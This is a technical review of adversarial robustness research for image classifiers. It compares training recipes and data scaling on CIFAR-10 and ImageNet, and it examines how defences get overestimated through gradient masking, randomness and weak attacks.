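Singh and colleagues compared a vision transformer (ViT), ConvNeXt, and a hybrid of the two called Isotropic ConvNeXt. A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token using all the others. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that slides small filters over the image and shrinks it in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt makes tokens as a ViT does but processes them with filters.

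All the networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, with two attack steps per image. The baseline recipe started from random weights, used random cropping as its only augmentation and ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. The team then added three changes, one on top of another:

1. Start from a network that has already learned to classify clean ImageNet photographs.
2. Augment heavily, by distorting the training images, erasing parts of them and blending them with one another.
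3. Train for 300 epochs.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack after each change. "Conv stem" marks networks whose architecture was changed to have a convolutional first stage.

| Network | Baseline | + clean start | + heavy augmentation | + 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, conv stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
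| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, conv stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, conv stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |

Starting adversarial training from a network already trained on clean images adds between 4.5 and 9.9 points without extra images. Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely in its early stages, and a network that already classifies well gets through this period more easily.

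Earlier ImageNet studies had advised against heavy augmentation because training collapsed or diverged. Singh and colleagues saw the same failure when they started a ConvNeXt from random weights, but not when they started from a clean-trained network, so the advice does not hold for every initialization. Heavy augmentation added about 5 points to the ConvNeXts and almost nothing to the other networks, at least within 50 epochs.

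On ImageNet, longer training improved the robustness of all six networks, by 2.0 to 5.7 points. Mo and colleagues (2022) had concluded that longer training doesn't improve robustness, but they worked with CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The 300-epoch runs all used heavy augmentation, so they don't show whether extra epochs would help with random cropping alone.

Other findings did carry over. Mo and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, was no better for robust CIFAR-10 networks than pretraining on ordinary ImageNet. Singh and colleagues later found the same for robust ImageNet networks, where the larger collection changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Smooth activation functions, which replace the sharp corner in a neuron's response with a curve, first improved robustness on ImageNet, and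 later work confirmed the benefit on CIFAR-10.

The training recipe affects scores enough to upset comparisons between architectures, so a ranking of designs trained with different recipes may reflect the recipes instead. The same ConvNeXt-T scored 44.4% in an earlier study and 46.5% with Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch recipe, which took about a third less computation, excluding the clean pretraining. Their best small network, a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional first stage and three attack steps in training, scored 50.2% with 28.6 million parameters. RobArch-L, a ResNet-style design with 104 million parameters, had scored 48.9%.

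### The first stage of the network

A standard ViT cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, and its first stage turns the 768 values in each patch into a token with a single linear step. The convolutional first stage instead has four layers of small overlapping filters, each followed by normalisation and a nonlinear step. Each layer halves the side of the image, from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14, so the result is still 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. This change adds 3.3% to the parameters of ViT-S and 8.1% to its computation. ConvNeXt normally starts with 4×4 patches, so its new first stage has only two layers.

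Singh and colleagues also tested the networks against attacks they hadn't been trained to resist, using ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 2 and ℓ1 perturbations of up to 75. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. The table shows robust accuracy after the full recipe, without and with the convolutional first stage.

| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
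| ViT-S | 44.0% → 48.1% | 37.5% → 50.4% | 15.1% → 26.7% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 44.2% → 45.9% | 36.6% → 49.2% | 14.9% → 27.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% → 49.5% | 38.0% → 48.4% | 14.9% → 24.5% |

The gains are largest against attacks not used in training. ConvNeXt-T gained 0.9 points under ℓ∞ and 10.4 under ℓ2, so an ℓ∞ leaderboard would show only the smaller improvement. The gains shrink in larger networks. After 50 epochs, ViT-B gained 2.6 points under ℓ∞ and 2.2 under ℓ2, while ConvNeXt-B gained 0.1 and 1.6.

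This effect does not show up on CIFAR-10 because the images are too small for the standard first stage. A 32×32 image contains only four patches of 16×16 pixels, and four tokens are too few to describe an image in detail. Researchers who train ViTs on CIFAR-10 therefore use smaller patches. *S2O* (2026), which adds a term based on weight statistics to adversarial training, used 4×4 patches. Others use 2×2 patches, so the first step combines 12 values instead of 768. Twelve values are almost too few to combine gradually, and the four-layer version of the gradual first stage would reduce the whole image to 2×2 tokens.

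Singh and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they moved their ConvNeXts to CIFAR-10, and had to change the filters in the first stage so that they no longer shrank the image. A CIFAR-10 test of a convolutional first stage therefore tests a different component from the one used on ImageNet.

Nobody, including Singh and colleagues, has yet explained why the gradual version helps so much against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Their trials give mixed evidence on whether small filters are the reason. In a ConvNeXt-T, a two-layer first stage that began with 3×3 filters scored 47.8% under ℓ2, while one that began with 7×7 filters scored 38.8%, hardly better than the 38.1% of the ordinary patches. In a ViT-S, however, two layers of 7×7 filters raised ℓ2 robustness from 37.4% to 46.2%.

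ImageNet users resize photographs anyway, so they can also change the image size after training. All eight networks that Singh and colleagues tested this way were trained at 224 pixels but were most robust at 256 or 288. The largest ConvNeXt's robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3% at 256 pixels. A larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change, but at 4/255 the network's gain from the added detail outweighed this. At 8/255, the attacker benefited more by 288 pixels, where robust accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.8%.

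### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that robust networks need more training images than ordinary ones. They analysed a toy problem with two classes and d input values. In one class, every value equals a pattern value of +1 or −1 plus random noise with standard deviation σ. In the other class the pattern has the opposite signs. The noise is strong, with σ equal to a small constant c times d^(1/4). The argument runs roughly as follows:

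1. Take n labelled examples, reverse the signs of those from the second class, and average them. Each value of the average is the pattern value plus noise of about σ/√n.
2. Classify a new input by multiplying each value by the matching value of the average and adding up the results. With a single example, the useful part of the total is about d and the random part about σ²√d, which equals c²d. If c is small, one example is enough for good clean accuracy, however many values the input has.
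3. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With few examples, the weights are mostly noise and their sum is about dσ/√n. The attacker wins if εσ/√n is greater than about 1.
4. The defender therefore needs about ε²σ² examples, or c²ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this in the toy problem. One example is enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows with √d. But the result depends on the type of data. In a second toy problem, where every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples for robustness.

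√d is seven times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, but the usual ε is half as large, which divides ε² by four. The formula therefore predicts that ImageNet needs 1.75 times as many examples. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but only about 1,280 per class against 5,000. The toy problem is much too simple to show which of these figures matters for photographs. It does predict that extra data will help robust training more than ordinary training, and the CIFAR-10 results are consistent with that.

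### Generated images on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so any extra ones must come from elsewhere. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated them with a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise from a random start, and set a leaderboard record without any outside dataset. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reused 50 million of these images and varied their share of the training data. Their ViT-B/2, a vision transformer with 2×2 patches, gave the following results against a 40-step PGD attack.

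| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training on generated images raised the ViT's robust accuracy by almost 17 points, and a network trained only on generated images did about as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated ones. The result doesn't directly confirm Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, which concerns fresh examples, because the generator learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs and produces variations on them. Clean accuracy also rose by 17 points, which suggests that the ViT had been memorising the small training set, not just failing to learn robustness.

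With the same data, a transformer slightly outperformed a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where WideResNets had led the leaderboard for years and transformers had a reputation for hardly working. After 2,000 epochs with generated images, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many parameters. A larger ViT that trained for 10,000 epochs scored 74.97%, above the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench's April 2026 ranking, which doesn't include that ViT. The longer training makes this result a poor comparison of architectures, but it shows that transformers can work very well on CIFAR-10 with enough images.

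Even on the same dataset, training settings that worked for WideResNets didn't all suit ViTs. A common form of adversarial training uses a coefficient β to weight stability under attack against clean accuracy. The best value was 5 for WideResNets and 3 for ViTs. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for CIFAR-10, the ViT reached only 75.06% clean accuracy, compared with 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. Switching a WideResNet to Lion made almost no difference.

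In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether generated training images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate leaderboard scores. If so, part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 would be specific to that test set, and there would be less reason to expect it elsewhere.

### AdvXL and web-scale training

On ImageNet, the largest increase in data has come from real photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, introduced AdvXL, a method that makes adversarial training affordable for networks with up to a billion parameters and collections of more than a billion images. It has two main stages:

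1. Pretraining uses small images, usually 112×112 or 84×84 pixels, and weak attacks of one or two steps. It is long, with up to 5.12 billion training samples.
2. Fine-tuning on ImageNet uses full 224×224 images and three-step attacks. It is short, with 38.4 million samples. The largest networks then get an even shorter run at 336 pixels.

Pictures from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The text encoder stays fixed while the image encoder learns to place each picture close to its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. During this training, an adversarial attack alters each picture to break the match. The resulting image encoders can later process images for a vision-language model.

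Wang, Li and colleagues tested each way of reducing computation on ImageNet with a medium-sized ViT and a 20-step PGD attack. Pretraining at 112 pixels instead of 224 cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three quarters of the patches cut computation by the same amount but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%, presumably because a shrunken image keeps more of the useful information. Pretraining with one attack step instead of three halved the computation and gave the same 52.5%. Without fine-tuning, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

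These savings allowed the team to increase data and network size together. Replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H improved robust accuracy by only 0.2 points on ordinary ImageNet, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K added. Adding ImageNet-21K also improved ViT-L by 1.4 points when the number of training samples stayed the same, so the benefit came from more varied images and not just from longer training.

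The largest network, ViT-g, was pretrained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter 11.4 points higher than the previous best network, a Swin-L trained on ImageNet alone. Although ViT-g was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, its robust accuracy was 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, at the budgets Singh and colleagues used. Its training took about 12 times as much computation as the Swin-L's. The team estimates that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the steps taken to reduce computation.

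This method can't be tested on CIFAR-10. A photograph reduced from 224 to 84 pixels a side is still easy to recognise, but the same reduction would shrink a CIFAR-10 image to 12 pixels a side. CIFAR-10 also has only ten class names and no captions. Generated images can make its training set a thousand times larger, but they still show the same ten kinds of object.

AdvXL does share one result with the CIFAR-10 experiments: transformers gain more from extra data than convolutional networks do. With ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt beat a ViT 54.2% to 52.5%. With 400 million captioned web images added and larger versions of both, the ViT led 62.2% to 58.5%. For both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a claim that one architecture is more robust than another therefore needs to include how much data each was trained on.

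### Do generated images help on ImageNet?

For several years, the gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to ImageNet. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvements from earlier attempts as limited. When Wu, Huang and colleagues increased both the amount of generated data and the size of the network, the training loss began to oscillate, which led the network to overfit to the attacks it saw in training. They changed the training procedure to control this and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

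This score is level with AdvXL's 71.0%, since scores near 71% on the usual 5,000 ImageNet test images have a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The method combines generated data, larger networks and a new training procedure, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the generated images. ImageNet results now support the claim that generated images improve robustness, but simply adding millions of them to a standard training recipe, as was done on CIFAR-10, was not enough.

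### The same change on both datasets

Three changes have been tested similarly enough on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to compare. The CIFAR-10 figures come from Wu, Song and colleagues. The ImageNet figures come from Singh and colleagues for training length and from Wang, Li and colleagues for the other two changes.

| Change | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ViT (B to L) | 71.31% → 72.17% (+0.9) | 52.5% → 54.7% (+2.2) |
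| Longer training | 71.31% → 72.52% (+1.2) | 39.2% → 44.0% (+4.8) |
| More images | 56.85% → 73.77% (+16.9) | 54.7% → 56.1% (+1.4) |

All three changes help on both datasets, but by different amounts. The attacks and starting points differ between rows. Training was extended from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and from 50 to 300 on ImageNet. The extra images were generated for CIFAR-10 and were photographs for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also started with far fewer images, which probably explains much of the difference in the last row.

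The row on longer training casts doubt on Mo and colleagues' conclusion even for CIFAR-10, where extra epochs did help once the network had 50 million generated images to learn from. Whether longer training helps may depend more on the variety of the training images than on which dataset is used.

Recent methods for improving adversarial training also yield gains of a few points on larger images. S2O improves the robust accuracy of two transformers on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, and the gains are larger on Imagenette, at 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S. Imagenette is an easy test of scale, however, because it has only ten classes and both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the source of its images.

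*Generalist++* (2025) extends a method for balancing clean and robust accuracy from small datasets to the full ImageNet. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points. Training used three attack steps instead of ten to reduce computation.

Fast training methods may differ more at scale. *SORA* (2026), a fast method that needs only one attack step per image, reached 57.26% clean and 18.56% robust accuracy at 8/255 on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. N-FGSM, an established fast method, reached 49.38% and 15.52%. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to 1.90%, while SORA's was 35.54%. Evidently, good scores on one dataset don't rule out a fast method failing on another.

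### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but lowers their clean accuracy, by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet in Bunzel's comparison. He matched robust networks on four leaderboards with ordinary ones, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. For a WideResNet-70-16, for example, he used the published accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8.

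All the approximate matches are on the CIFAR leaderboards. The average loss across only the 41 direct matches on CIFAR-10 is 7.92 points, even closer to the ImageNet figure. All 30 ImageNet matches count as direct, though they pair networks that have a convolutional first stage with networks of the standard design. Bunzel also took the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of several common architectures from an older training recipe, and a newer recipe would make the loss look larger.

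A similar loss of clean accuracy in percentage points is a larger relative increase in error on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a loss of 7.59 points raises the average error rate on clean images from about 5% to 12.5%, a factor of 2.5. On ImageNet, the error rate rises from about 18% to 27%, a factor of 1.5. The ImageNet networks also only had to resist changes half as large to each pixel value, so the similarity of the two average losses may be partly a coincidence. The finding that robustness lowers clean accuracy has carried over to ImageNet, but these results don't support a fixed loss of about eight points.

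More data can offset some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy. On ImageNet, AdvXL's largest network is 5 points more accurate on clean images than the Swin-L it replaced.

### From ImageNet back to CIFAR-10

Robustness can also transfer in the opposite direction, from ImageNet to smaller datasets. Singh and colleagues took ImageNet networks adversarially trained against perturbations of 8/255, replaced the final layer with one for the new classes, and continued adversarial training on a smaller dataset for 20 epochs. They compared their ConvNeXts with XCiT transformers that an earlier team had transferred in the same way. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

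| Dataset (pixels a side) | XCiT-S | ConvNeXt-T | XCiT-L | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (224) | 25.0% | 29.6% | 28.7% | 33.2% |
| Flowers-102 (224) | 47.91% | 50.89% | – | 54.77% |
| CIFAR-100 (32) | 32.19% | 32.30% | 35.08% | 34.24% |
| CIFAR-10 (32) | 56.14% | 55.97% | 57.58% | 58.17% |

On ImageNet, each ConvNeXt leads the XCiT of similar size by about 4.5 points. The smaller ConvNeXt also leads by 3 points on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs at the same image size. On the CIFAR datasets the gaps almost disappear, and XCiT leads in two of the four comparisons. With only the CIFAR-10 results, a researcher would have no clear reason to prefer either architecture.

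Three sizes of XCiT keep the same order on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards, but the CIFAR-10 versions started from robust ImageNet networks. The two sets of scores are therefore not independent, which makes the matching order weaker evidence that model rankings carry over from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

Clean accuracy transferred to CIFAR-10 much better than robustness did. ConvNeXt-B reached 93.55% on clean images, almost the same as the 93.68% of the leaderboard's top network. But its robust accuracy of 58.17% was more than 15 points below that network's and 9 points below that of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with generated CIFAR-10 images. The WideResNet trained for far longer than the 20 epochs of ConvNeXt-B's fine-tuning, and Singh and colleagues expect better fine-tuning to narrow the gap.

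## Attack strength and overestimated defences

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy, so a defence can score well because it is strong or because the attacks on it were weak. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. If such a defence's CIFAR-10 score is too high, any claim about a larger model that relies on that score is unsupported.

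Even well-tested robustness scores can fall slightly under new attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, wrote a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding the one that fools the most extra images per attack step. They built one set for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and ran them without further tuning on 45 leading RobustBench defences. They found a lower robust accuracy than any earlier evaluation for 29 of the defences. The 45 included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, so attacks tuned on CIFAR-10 carried over to other datasets quite well.

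### Gradient masking

Much larger errors come from gradient masking, because attacks fail when the gradient at an image no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "truck". The usual formula, softmax, turns the gap of 2 into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, for "cat". The loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, and an attacker can use its gradient to find pixel changes that would raise it.

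Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 increases the gap to 200 and reduces the probability of "truck" to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The scaling never changes which score is highest, so the two classifiers give the same answer on every image and are equally robust. Yet their robust accuracy measured with PGD might be 0% for the original and over 90% for the scaled version.

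An adaptive attack would divide the scores by 100 and proceed as usual. AutoAttack's APGD-DLR also handles this case. Other defences hide gradients in ways that a fixed set of attacks wasn't designed to handle.

### Randomness and combined predictions

Randomised defences make gradients noisy. Suppose raising one pixel value increases the loss by 0.1 per unit on average, but the defence adds new noise on each run, which gives the measured gradient a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement has the right sign only 54% of the time, so PGD moves almost at random. The average of 100 measurements has the right sign 84% of the time. This averaging, called expectation over transformation, makes each attack step take 100 times as much computation, so an evaluator may stop too early and report a robustness score that is too high.

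Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested how much randomness contributes to robustness by fixing the noise in three random defences for CIFAR-10. Two stayed about as robust. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It scored 88% with fresh noise on every run, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns it was as robust as the original.

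Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The remaining 21 points are doubtful. An attacker could average over three known noise patterns with only three times the computation, so the high score with three patterns may mean that the noise disrupted the attack, not that the images were safe.

Randomised defences also have a weakness that the usual score doesn't measure. If a classifier labels an altered image correctly 95% of the time, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 40% chance of at least one error. A classifier with fixed noise would give the same answer all ten times.

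Combining several predictions can hide gradients even without randomness. Suppose a defence takes the median of three classifiers' "truck" scores, which are 1, 2 and 3. The gradient depends only on the classifier that scored 2. Raising its score to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising it further has no effect, so the attack must then work on a different classifier. If the defence used the mean, raising any of the scores would raise the result, and the attacker could use the gradient to influence all three classifiers.

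### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence combined both of these features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from the small, constant movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views of an object. Their CIFAR-10 classifier works as follows:

1. Shrink the image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarge these copies back to 32, and stack them with the original. Add random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and small changes in contrast and colour to each version.
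2. Pass the stack through a ResNet-152 and have a small classifier at each of several layers score the ten classes.
3. Combine the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. It shifts each layer's scores so that its top class gets 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. Finally, it takes a middling score for each class, the third-highest in the released code, so that no single overconfident layer decides the answer.

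The intermediate layers are useful because an attack on the final output doesn't fool all of them. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly classify it as a dog.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which were 5 and 9 points above the best published results. They found the larger gain on CIFAR-100 promising because it suggested that the method would be most useful on harder datasets. Attacks on the network also changed images in ways that people could interpret, such as adding cat-like features when the target was "cat". Many robust networks have this property, so it seemed to be independent evidence that the defence worked.

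In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the official code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%, about 10 points below the original claim, because the larger models and longer training runs behind that claim weren't public. They then looked for gradient masking and found sharp spikes in a plot of the loss around an image. The spikes mostly disappeared when they fixed the random noise.

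They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checking whether the attack could find it. The attack passed only 60% of these tests, so it was too weak to show that an image was safe.

The team next built a stronger attack in stages. The table gives the defence's accuracy after each one.

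| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + aim at a copy that uses the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average the gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

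The attack on CIFAR-10 improved most when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain mean while searching for adversarial examples, then used those examples against the real defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, the examples would have failed. All the techniques already existed, but the researchers had to choose and combine them for this particular defence.

The first version of their report understated the defence's robustness because of a bug in the attack code. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Small permitted changes therefore added up to perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

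Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who then became co-authors of the report, ran a separate evaluation with a different attack and got 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The agreement between the two evaluations makes another large bug unlikely. The tests used only 100 images per dataset, so the exact figures are uncertain, but sampling error can't explain a drop of 51 points on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained versions weren't public either, so this evaluation didn't cover them.

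The corrected scores remove the basis for extending the method to larger images. On CIFAR-10, the tested network's robust accuracy is far below the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' 2018 network. The apparent advantage on harder datasets came from comparing an inflated score with much more reliable ones. The case also shows that changes people can interpret do not prove that a network is robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had misled researchers in the same way.

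### From MNIST to CIFAR-10

A similar problem arose in 2017, when many researchers still tested defences on MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods that try to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Several appeared to work on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10.

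One detection method broke each image down into patterns ordered by how much they vary across the training set. Adversarial MNIST digits contained unusually large amounts of the least variable patterns, which made them easy to spot. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border around each digit, where the pixels are almost always zero but the attacks changed them slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and on them the method found no difference between clean and attacked images.

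The detector that worked best on MNIST compared the network's internal signals for an image with its signals for training images of the same class, and treated an image far from all of them as suspicious. To evade it on MNIST, an attacker needed perturbations with an average length of 3.81, up from 2.05, which is large enough that people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 80% of adversarial images as more typical of their class than the originals, so it was useless even against an attacker who didn't know about it.

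One detector switched off random parts of the network on each run and flagged images whose label kept changing. It caught 95% of ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 75% on MNIST. It still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then rewrote the attack to fool many randomly altered copies of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took perturbations about five times as large as those that fool an undefended network, though people still couldn't see them.

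A defence can succeed on one dataset because of an incidental feature of its images, such as a black border, and may work better or worse on another dataset. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time, but thought better defences might eventually need testing on harder datasets such as ImageNet.

### The cost of evaluation at scale

Careful evaluation takes much more computation as images and networks grow. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports how many forward and backward passes AutoAttack makes per image. One CIFAR-10 network with 67.8% robust accuracy needed 6,691, and an ImageNet network with 53.8% needed 5,320. A CIFAR-10 network with no ℓ∞ robustness needed only 192. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the network, so the most robust networks take the most computation to test.

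If the compute needed for a pass grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as it does for a convolutional network of fixed design, an ImageNet pass takes about 49 times as much compute as a CIFAR-10 pass. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, but leaderboard tests usually use 5,000.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
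| Passes per image | 6,691 | 5,320 | 5,320 |
| Cost per pass | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| Total cost | 67 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion |
| Ratio to CIFAR-10 | 1 | 19 | 195 |

The usual ImageNet test takes about 19 times as much computation as the CIFAR-10 test, even though it uses half as many images. The true ratio varies a lot between networks, because many ImageNet designs save computation by shrinking the image early, while others are much larger than any CIFAR-10 network.

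*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor, to test a Swin-L on 1,000 ImageNet images. At that rate, 5,000 images would take 27 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take more than 11 days.

An adaptive attack can take far more computation than AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each step, for a total of up to 40,000 gradients, or about 80,000 passes, per image. If AutoAttack makes about 6,000 passes per image on the Swin-L, an adaptive attack of that size would take roughly three days for 1,000 images and 15 days for 5,000.

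Researchers save time by testing fewer images or using weaker attacks. Testing fewer images makes the robustness score less precise, with possible error in either direction, while using fewer attack steps can only leave the score too high or unchanged. The 20-step PGD test used to compare AdvXL's training settings on ImageNet takes only 40 passes through the model per image, and tests of vision-language models often use similarly short attacks. If a large model seems more robust than a small one, part of the difference may come from testing the large model with a weaker attack.

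### Minimum-norm evaluation

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a network on each image, rather than testing a single fixed budget. One set of attacks therefore gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget. For example, if the smallest successful perturbations for three images are 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255, robust accuracy is 100% at a budget of 2/255, 67% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255.

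Scionis and colleagues combined several such attacks and chose how many passes to give each, within a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models on 1,000 images each. Thirteen of the 30 models were not used to choose the attacks, so they provide the fairest test.

On those 13 models, the new attacks did not improve on AutoAttack at the standard ℓ∞ budgets. AutoAttack's scores were 0.2 points lower on average. Judging by known attacks, leaderboard scores for adversarially trained networks are therefore probably not much too high.

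Under ℓ2, the attacks with 12,000 passes lowered AutoAttack's scores by an average of 0.7 points on the eight CIFAR-10 models and 2.9 points on the five ImageNet models. One ImageNet model fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. More than half of the ImageNet reduction had already appeared with 4,000 passes, so the extra passes explain only part of it. There are few ImageNet models and the ℓ2 perturbation budgets differ between the datasets, but the results suggest that an attack that gives nearly correct scores on CIFAR-10 can be less reliable on ImageNet.

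The budget also affects the rankings. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. To avoid choosing one budget, they measured the area under each model's curve across budgets and divided it by the area for an ideal model, which is as robust on each image as the most robust tested model for that image.

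The new ranking counts every perturbation budget up to the point where the ideal model has no robustness left. On CIFAR-10, it moved a network from third place under ℓ∞ at 8/255 to first overall, even though the network ranks only sixteenth under ℓ2. On ImageNet, two models with AutoAttack scores of 46.0% and 45.2% at 4/255 received overall scores of 65.9 and 74.1 out of 100, reversing their order. The ranking still involves a choice about which budgets matter, and the largest perturbations it counts may change what a person sees in the image.

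Testing can also stop early under this method, because additional passes can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model is less robust and needs no further testing. Stopping there would save two thirds of the computation, which matters most for large networks. But all the attacks in the set use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the method can't fairly evaluate defences that hide them. A defence such as "Ensemble everything everywhere" would still need an adaptive attack.

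Wang and colleagues propose a check that uses no attack and takes much less compute. It computes one gradient per image and measures how closely the areas where the network is most sensitive match the edges in the image. Across 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, it ordered pairs of models the same way as attack-based tests about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked five large vision-language models in 104 seconds using ten images.

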